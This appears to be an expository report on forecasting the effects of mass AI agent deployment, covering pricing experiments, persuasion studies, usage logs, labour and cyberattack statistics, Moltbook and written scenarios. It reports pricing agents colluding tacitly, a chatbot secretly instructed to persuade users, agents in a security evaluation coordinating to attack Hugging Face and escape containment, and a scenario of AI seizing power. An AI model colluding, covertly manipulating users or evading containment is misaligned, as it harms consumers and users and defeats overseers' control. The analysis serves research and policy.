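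Agents can also keep prices high without talking to each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices repeatedly, and varied the number of sellers and how alike they were. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
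|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with full market data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one older learning algorithm | 2–8% |

The results are reassuring for markets with many sellers and varied software, but less so for a town with three petrol stations or an industry whose firms all buy the same pricing agent. Using models of different sizes did not keep prices low, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

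Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and theory predicts that prices will fall to cost. Agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices every 25 periods drove prices down. When the two kinds competed with each other, one could hold a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both kept their prices above cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss these effects. Simpler learning algorithms can also keep prices high. Most of those in the study ended with prices near cost, but two copies of one algorithm, called UCB,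 stayed close to the maximum price.

Some designs use theory as a baseline. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated online marketplace where sellers can announce whether they intend to be truthful or deceptive before they list their goods. When there are enough buyers for everyone, theory predicts that all sellers will deceive and that their announcements will have no effect. If the announcements affect the outcome, the cause must be something about the language models.

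### Larger societies of agents

Markets of two to ten agents are far smaller than a population of a million. A 2025 simulation with 10,000 agents produced polarisation, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. The largest open-ended example from 2026 is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider it a strong example of scale but a poor source of evidence about autonomy. Outsiders reading a post can't tell whether the agent decided to write it or its owner told it to.

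Their paper, from November 2026, proposes that researchers study agent societies as a subject in their own right, rather than as stand-ins for human ones. A valid society, in their account, has four properties:

- **Individualized objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against those of the group. A team of coding agents with a planner and a reviewer does not qualify, because both serve one project.
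- **Rules and governance.** A shared system determines what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules. Agents that merely run into one another on the open internet have no such system.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make the decisions. Lee and colleagues exclude conventional trading algorithms, which carry out strategies that people wrote.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact repeatedly and influence one another. A chatbot with a billion users fails this test because its copies have no lasting relationships.

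They conclude that no existing system fully satisfies all four properties. When one does, they want researchers to study four kinds of behaviour in it. The first is commerce, including whether agents follow other agents' reviews. The second is conflict over scarce goods, for instance when wealthy users' agents take every appointment slot. The third is unsafe conduct such as deception and collusion, and the fourth is collective results that no individual agent intended, such as a prediction market in which every agent copies the earliest bets. To find causes, researchers would need to make each property adjustable, for instance by varying how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. The settings also interact, since very strict rules would leave agents too little freedom for social behaviour to emerge.

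The definition is useful for designing experiments but too narrow for forecasting. A million invoice agents that never communicate would not count as a society, but a shared fault could stop them all at once. Trading algorithms don't count either, although Agrawal and colleagues cite their part in the 2010 "flash crash" in US financial markets as an example of how automated trading can spread disruption.

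### Experiments on people

Other experiments measure how AI affects the people who use it, and some of the best evidence is on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

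The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

These participants had agreed to a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot they had built, which the voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income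 whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of those finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly income by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect of covert argument was just detectable, at about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

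The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This rarity explains only part of the difference between the covert and open versions. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was twice as large among people who received the argument because of their assignment, but that is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in a chat about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

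### From one conversation to a population

Forecasters can better estimate the effect on average opinion by multiplying the effect of a conversation by the share of people who have one and by the fraction of the effect that lasts. Multiplying 21 points by the number of chatbot users gives an alarming but meaningless answer. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign got 5% of a country's voters to have one such conversation, average opinion would shift by 0.65 points immediately, and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain ten months later. A campaign would therefore do best to wait until just before the vote.

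If the country has 50 million voters, that campaign also needs 2.5 million people to spend 14 minutes each, or about 580,000 hours in total. Agents can cheaply supply their side of those conversations, but voters would still have to give that time. Agents could, however, start conversations, which the chatbot in the covert experiment could not. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

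If AI replaces canvassers who would have spoken to the same voters, the gain is the 5.9-point difference between AI's effect and theirs, rather than AI's whole effect. If rival campaigns both use AI, their effects may largely cancel. A company using covert persuasion to win a vote would also gain less than the experiment suggests, because the experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. In a real campaign, about half of the users might already agree with the company, and it could win new votes only from the rest.

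A small average effect can still do harm, because a shift of half a point can decide a close enough election. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even their covert effect could matter in such a race. The simple multiplication also leaves out conversations between voters, who may pass on a persuasive claim or talk each other out of it.

### How far the results carry over

External validity is how far a result holds outside the experiment. If agents stand in for people, external validity requires them to behave like people. If the forecast is about agents themselves, it requires the laboratory agents to behave like the ones that firms deploy, whether or not they resemble people.

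The small models that Bin Tareaf tested were poor substitutes for people. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in about 20–50% of rounds. None of the twelve models fell in that range, and most cooperated almost always or almost never. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, eight of eleven models matched people in the first round, but none did in the last.

Trivial details changed the results, which is more worrying for forecasts about agents. One model cooperated 85% of the time, but listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut this by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to reason step by step reduced its cooperation from 100% to 1%. Changes to format alone significantly affected results in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes to what the agents were told did so in 56 of 111. Of the findings Bin Tareaf examined over 9,115 runs, only the formation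 of conventions held up well across such changes.

Simulations can also go wrong when models have memorised the experiment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made it sensible to reject any lower offer. One model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the usual human pattern instead of the new rules. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason.

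That exception suggests that newer models, which usually reason before they act, may not fail in the same way. Results in this field also go out of date quickly. The tipping points of 2% and 67% came from successive generations of the same model family, and developers have since replaced every model in that study. Forecasters can assume that the old numbers no longer describe newer models, but not that newer models will behave better.

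Simulated markets also lack most of the outside pressures on real sellers. No court can fine the sellers, no customer can complain to a newspaper, and no owner can look at the prices and switch the agent off. Any stakes exist only in the prompt. For example, Agrawal and colleagues told some sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they failed to keep healthy profit margins. These omissions can lead researchers to overestimate the danger, since antitrust law deters real firms, or to underestimate it, since real owners might tell their agents to collude.

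The persuasion experiments took place among real people and institutions, but they too could overestimate or underestimate how persuasive AI would be in deployment. Velez and colleagues probably made persuasion easier by choosing a topic on which few Americans have firm opinions and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But they deliberately gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company might.

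### Showing what is possible and testing remedies

The best argument for these experiments is that they can show that something is possible. For example, a few runs in which agents keep prices high without instructions from their owners are enough to refute the claim that this never happens, however artificial the market. The runs don't show how often it would happen in real markets.

Experimenters can also change an agent's notes and rerun the same events, which would be impossible with company directors. In a study that Garra describes, Fish and colleagues rewound finished simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. Prices were higher when they ran the market again from that point, so the concern had helped to raise prices.

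Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated that team's main experiment with a cheaper model and tested three remedies, all for about $100. The effect was in the same direction as in the original but weaker. Two agents told in their prompt not to undermine profitability charged more than two told that lower prices attract customers. The first pair averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

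Telling those agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced the figure to 0.24. Deducting damages from their profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 0.08, although the agents did not know about the rule. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random around the competitive level pushed the figure below zero. Part of this drop came from ordinary competition, because the third seller took customers from both agents. Garra ran each version only seven times per prompt, so the ranking is tentative.

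Warnings also worked poorly in the metals market when they conflicted with other instructions. Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers who knew a regulator was reading their messages traded at an average of $86.24, below the competitive price. When the sellers also had the message about decommissioning, the average was $96.16, almost the same as when they had that message but no regulator was present. A competition authority considering a warning system could run such a test before adopting it and again whenever firms switched to a new model.

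## Usage data, economic statistics and incidents

People already use agents for real work, and the companies that supply the models keep records of that use. Statistical offices and security agencies collect figures that should eventually show its effects. These records and figures come from outside the laboratory, but they were not designed to test forecasts.

### How much freedom people give agents

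Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources, Claude Code and the company's public API. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. In the API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents, it sees separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) and can't reliably join them into sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the interactions, so Claude rated each tool call for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

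Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because this increase was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic infers that it came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more.

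A forecaster who extended that near-doubling every three months would have predicted 12-hour turns by January 2027. But the figure fell after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about six weeks. New users with small tasks can lower the figure even if existing users change nothing.

Claude Code asks permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session, which would explain part of the pattern.

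People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest API tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

Even if only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, 100 million agents each taking 100 actions a day would take 80 million irreversible actions daily. Most would be harmless emails, but we can't tell from the percentage how many would be payments sent by mistake.

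Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. These data do not fully support The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, because Anthropic sampled actions, and a coding agent may take hundreds of them on one job. An agent that pays an invoice in five steps would look rare in such a sample even if many firms used one.

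### Who makes the decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction led to around ten actions.

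The classifier also rated how well users understood their task, which is different from being able to program. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that task. Experts' instructions set off 12 actions on average, compared with 5 for novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better.

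Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software professionals had verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This gives some support to the prediction that agents spread expertise to people who lacked it, although users still needed to know their own field. That requirement also makes it harder to express agents as an equivalent number of workers, because an agent whose output depends on a competent person directing it is a poor match for an employee who can work alone.

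Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated price of the average task on a freelance marketplace rose 27%. Anthropic considers these price estimates rough and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

### What a developer's own logs leave out

The June study excluded sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic acknowledges are a substantial share of activity. These sessions matter most for forecasting mass deployment. An invoice agent that runs overnight would be missing from the June data and would appear in the February data only as unconnected tool calls.

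Each developer also sees only its own customers' usage, and firms that run an open model on their own machines may leave no record with any developer. The logs cover only the session itself, so they can show that an agent wrote a program, but not whether anybody used it or whether the firm then hired one fewer programmer. Even in the API traffic that looked riskiest, Anthropic often could not distinguish a real action from a test, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts were security exercises.

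Such logs therefore show only part of the direct effects and almost none of the indirect ones. Neither study reports how often agents at many firms failed at the same time. Anthropic could look for such failures in its own traffic, but detecting a fault in a cloud service that several developers share would require them to pool their records. The company selling the agents also decides what to measure and publish, which is a conflict of interest, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

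### Jobs, productivity and pay

If agents are replacing large numbers of workers, employment statistics should eventually show it. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) offers mixed evidence. Economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the totals for September and October, but unemployment fell to 4.0%.

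The US unemployment rate fell to 4% in November because people left the labour market. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. A bookkeeper who retires early after being displaced by AI isn't counted as unemployed. But workforces also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, and one economist quoted by Rainey called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because, in the economist's view, firms had run out of people to hire.

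Monthly job figures are also noisy. A chart in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) shows a loss of 156,000 jobs in February 2026 and a gain of 214,000 in March. If agents eliminated 20,000 jobs every month, the total would reach 240,000 in a year, but no single month's report could reveal the loss.

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI does not fully solve this problem, because the count depends on what companies choose to say. A firm that hired too many people may attribute its layoffs to AI, while another that replaced staff with agents may call it restructuring. The count also misses jobs that were never created. If a growing wholesaler buys an invoice agent instead of hiring a second clerk, there is no layoff to count.

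Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise if agents do much useful work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that Claude made them 50% more productive. That may be too high, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the 50% is right and applies to every software developer in a country where they supply 2% of output, national output per hour would rise by only about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

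Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. Rainey reports that US hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, so real wages fell by about 0.7%. If output per hour grew by, say, 2% over the same year, labour's share would shrink by roughly 2.7%, for example from 50% of income to 48.7%. The model of agents as substitute workers predicts a fall in labour's share, but the same fall can happen whenever prices rise faster than pay, so this calculation doesn't identify the cause.

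New demand also hides displacement. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, so an hour of agent work doesn't always remove an hour of human work. Some of this demand may be temporary. Factories need fewer people once the data centres have their equipment, and the hidden displacement could then suddenly become visible.

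The timing of the statistics matters most for the largest forecasts. Data from 2026 can't refute Li and Bye's estimate of hundreds of millions of agents, because it rests on memory shipments through 2027. But the data can show how fast later figures would have to change for a forecast to come true. Citrini's scenario has US unemployment at 10.2% in June 2028. With a labour force of about 170 million, reaching that rate from 4.0% would require the number of unemployed people to rise by an average of about 550,000 a month from November 2026. A rate still near 4% at the start of 2028 would make the scenario very hard to defend.

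Economists cannot use national totals to test a forecast of small job losses. They would have to compare occupations, or match firms that adopted agents early with similar firms that did not. But the early adopters may be taking customers from the late ones, and the comparison of firms would then overstate how many jobs agents create across the industry.

### Attack and defence

Cyberattack figures allow a somewhat better test, because officials made predictions shortly before the evidence changed. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders and that attacks would probably grow. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported at the time that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

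On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no matching increase in attackers' use of the flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

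The officials got the direction right, but they gave no number or probability, so nobody can score their forecast. A security agency that often warns of rising attacks will also sometimes be correct. The evidence was slow to arrive, as attacks had apparently been increasing for weeks when the agency's experts said they could not yet see an increase.

The details fit the mechanism in which attacks can increase without more human attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster than people and cost little to run. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, though later versions may be harder to spot. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have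 prevented nearly everything it had seen.

So attackers had increased the volume of their attacks more than their skill, and the damage fell mainly on organisations that had neglected basic security. Defenders had also benefited. Horne noted that the maintainers of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

Japan publishes actual counts for personal data breaches, which companies must report to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the counts for unauthorised access, from which daily averages can be calculated.

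| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

A fivefold rise in reports within weeks is too large to be noise, but reports can rise faster than attacks. An attack on one company's customer-data service on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 firms, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each affected firm files its own report, a few attacks on shared suppliers can produce most of a surge. This kind of correlated failure through shared infrastructure can happen without a fault in any AI agent.

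The same article cites a private survey that counted 237 breaches in all of November, 52 of them at cloud service providers. That is far below the commission's total for half of October, so the apparent number of breaches depends heavily on who counts them and how. The commission's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they are too low for the economy as a whole. Publicity can raise the count, since a company that reads about breaches may search its systems and find an old one.

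AI's role in the Japanese surge is an inference, because the statistics do not count AI-assisted breaches separately. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The British report gives better evidence of AI's role, but it covers a different country and has no comparable count.

Neither shows whether attack has gained on defence, which would require the number of attempts as well as successes. If attempts in Japan rose tenfold while breaches rose fivefold, the share of attempts that succeeded would halve, so defenders would be doing better per attempt even though five times as many firms lost data. Epoch AI's two polls of US adults found no increase in cyber incidents, but they don't settle the question either, because the later one took place in September.

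### Moltbook and its human operators

Breach statistics rarely show whether an agent or a person chose the target. A similar problem arose with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Soon after it opened on 28 January 2026, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of 88 agents per account.

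In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the agents' activity was directed by people. The software that runs the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

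Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. About 46,000 other agents had posted too little to classify. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human direction, one followed a suggestion in the platform's instructions, and the origin of the sixth was unclear.

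The exact percentages deserve caution. An agent can post promotional material on a regular schedule because its owner told it to, and Li found no link between the timing scores and signs of human influence in the posts' content. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that the irregular agents came back first, as one would expect if people were operating them. But Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that the scheduled agents resumed before the human operators, without needing to be reconnected, which contradicts the first account. The evidence that people started the best-known episodes is stronger than the estimate of how many agents acted alone.

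Such a platform is relevant to forecasts even when humans direct the agents, because one person with many agents can disrupt a public forum. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all the comments and posted almost all of theirs on one day. *Humans welcome to observe* (2026) also found that a small number of automated agents could flood the site with posts less than a minute apart.

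Agents on Moltbook had little effect on one another. When one commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also found sparse and unequal contact, and a study described in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* found that agents did not learn from one another. Conditions were very different in the naming game, where Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for matching. Agents on Moltbook gained nothing by agreeing with each other and might never meet again.

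### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, agents that shared a task but were supposed to work separately began to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greenblatt (2026), chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack.

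Researchers had foreseen this kind of event in general terms. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy includes unwanted cooperation among agents, though any long enough list of possible failures will include something similar to what happens. The event itself surprised even specialists. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

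Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One case is enough to refute such a guarantee and to show that hundreds of agents can coordinate without being told to, outside a simulation designed to study coordination.

The incident provides much less evidence about frequency, because that depends on how many similar evaluations ended without trouble. If there were 100 evaluations, one incident would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the rate per evaluation. If there were 10,000, the upper limit would fall to about 0.06%. The 700 attackers also don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence, since the agents influenced one another. When the correlation between agents' behaviour is ρ, a group of n agents provides about as much information on the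 average rate as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The setting further limits what the incident can teach about ordinary deployments, because these agents were being tested on hacking skill, which is not part of a wholesaler's invoice agent's job. But Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means, so this general type of breach is unlikely to be peculiar to one laboratory. The count includes only incidents that a company noticed and disclosed.

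The outside investigation was also narrow. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which took part, wants outside researchers to be able to establish causes by rerunning the same models in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that they would need to search the training data. Such a search could show how often similar behaviour had occurred before anyone outside the company heard of it.

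## Written scenarios

A scenario combines several causes in one dated story, whereas usage logs and statistics describe agents at today's scale and an argument from mechanisms usually follows one cause at a time. The dated story lets readers check whether the causes fit together. For example, if a scenario has a million firms adopting invoice agents in 2028 and regulators first noticing in 2030, a reader who has worked in a bank might object that auditors would have raised the issue within a year.

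### Building a scenario

Planners usually start by choosing drivers, the few uncertain factors that would most change the outcome. For invoice agents, the drivers might be how many firms adopt the agents and whether the agents share a model. For each scenario, the planners then fix assumptions about each driver and work forward, asking at every step what firms, banks and criminals would do next. Finally, they test possible decisions in each scenario. The table gives invented annual costs, in millions of dollars, for a central bank considering three policies.

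| | Few agents | Many agents, several models | Many agents, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No new rule** | 0 | 20 | 900 |
| **Hold duplicate payments for a day** | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| **Ban payments without human approval** | 5 | 300 | 300 |

Holding duplicate payments for one day is never more than $10 million worse than the best choice, while having no rule could be $800 million worse and a ban $285 million worse. The bank can therefore defend the hold even if its planners disagree about how likely each future is. But the result depends on which futures they considered. If nobody had imagined a shared model, having no rule would never have looked more than $5 million worse than the best choice, and the bank would probably have done nothing.

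Some writers describe one future in detail rather than a set of alternatives. They give dates and numbers that others can later check, and accept that many details will be wrong. A set of alternatives is safer for planning but harder to refute, because almost anything that happens will resemble some part of it.

### One detailed forecast

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms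 and test scores. For 2027, the team had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research, and they thought progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

If a writer picks the most likely event at every step, the story as a whole is unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A story written this way would never include the event, because in any given month it probably won't happen. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, although critics could have called each added surprise improbable.

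In the story, the agents of mid-2025 can order food or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents do better and begin to work like employees. By early 2026 they help the leading company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, improve its algorithms 50% faster. Late that year a model ten times cheaper spreads through the economy, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an agent that codes better than any person. Its algorithms then improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments take time and coding is only part of research.

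Those 200,000 copies are less than 1% of Li and Bye's lowest estimate of how many frontier agents the world's chips could run, so the turning point in *AI 2027* doesn't require mass deployment. It happens inside one company and affects the rest of society later. By the end of 2027, the AI far exceeds people at every cognitive task and has its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee chooses to keep racing, agents spread through government and industry, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee chooses to pause long enough to build a safer system.

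Lifland's team also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The hopeful ending therefore depends heavily on a quick technical solution. In July 2026 the group returned to the problem with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

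### Which year, and how sure

The title *AI 2027* refers to the year the team thought most likely, though many readers took it to mean that the team was confident about 2027. The most likely year can differ from the year by which a forecaster gives even odds. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think it more likely than not that the milestone would come after 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that when *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. By AGI they meant AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

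By January 2026, both dates had moved later, to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland. Some of the change came from the team correcting mistakes that outside critics had found in its model. The forecasts moved earlier in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

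A simple calculation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI multiplied the productivity of programmers at the leading companies by 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when the multiple reached 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current multiple, based on a study by METR, is 1.04, and starting from there gives spring 2030. The date therefore shifts by about two years depending on the current multiple, which companies measure largely by asking their own staff.

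The August forecasts are also conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The team had earlier been unclear about this assumption, which some members had been making and others had not thought much about. Quoting the dates as unconditional predictions leaves out the chance of a slowdown.

### Checking the story against events

The AI 2027 scenario made concrete predictions, so the team could compare them with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.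 As the scenario described, personal assistants struggled to attract users, while coding agents quickly became popular.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment, later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. The team graded its own work, and the results depend on the method of averaging. In the first assessment, averaging over individual predictions rather than categories gave 75% or 84% instead of 65%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. However, the team published each prediction and its result, so critics can recalculate the figures.

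A single pace also obscures differences between parts of the story. Revenue and most measures of computing power roughly kept to the predicted schedule, while coding scores fell behind it. The political predictions were further off. In the story, China merges its AI projects and commits fully to the race in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened. The story's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. So far, the story has been most accurate about what agents can do and earn, and least accurate about how people respond, which matters most for judging indirect effects.

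### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival forecast, "AI as Normal Technology", in the same month as *AI 2027*. Their category of normal technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and reorganising organisations around those products are separate processes, and the last is slow. They also expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They therefore advise governments to favour resilience over restrictions on models.

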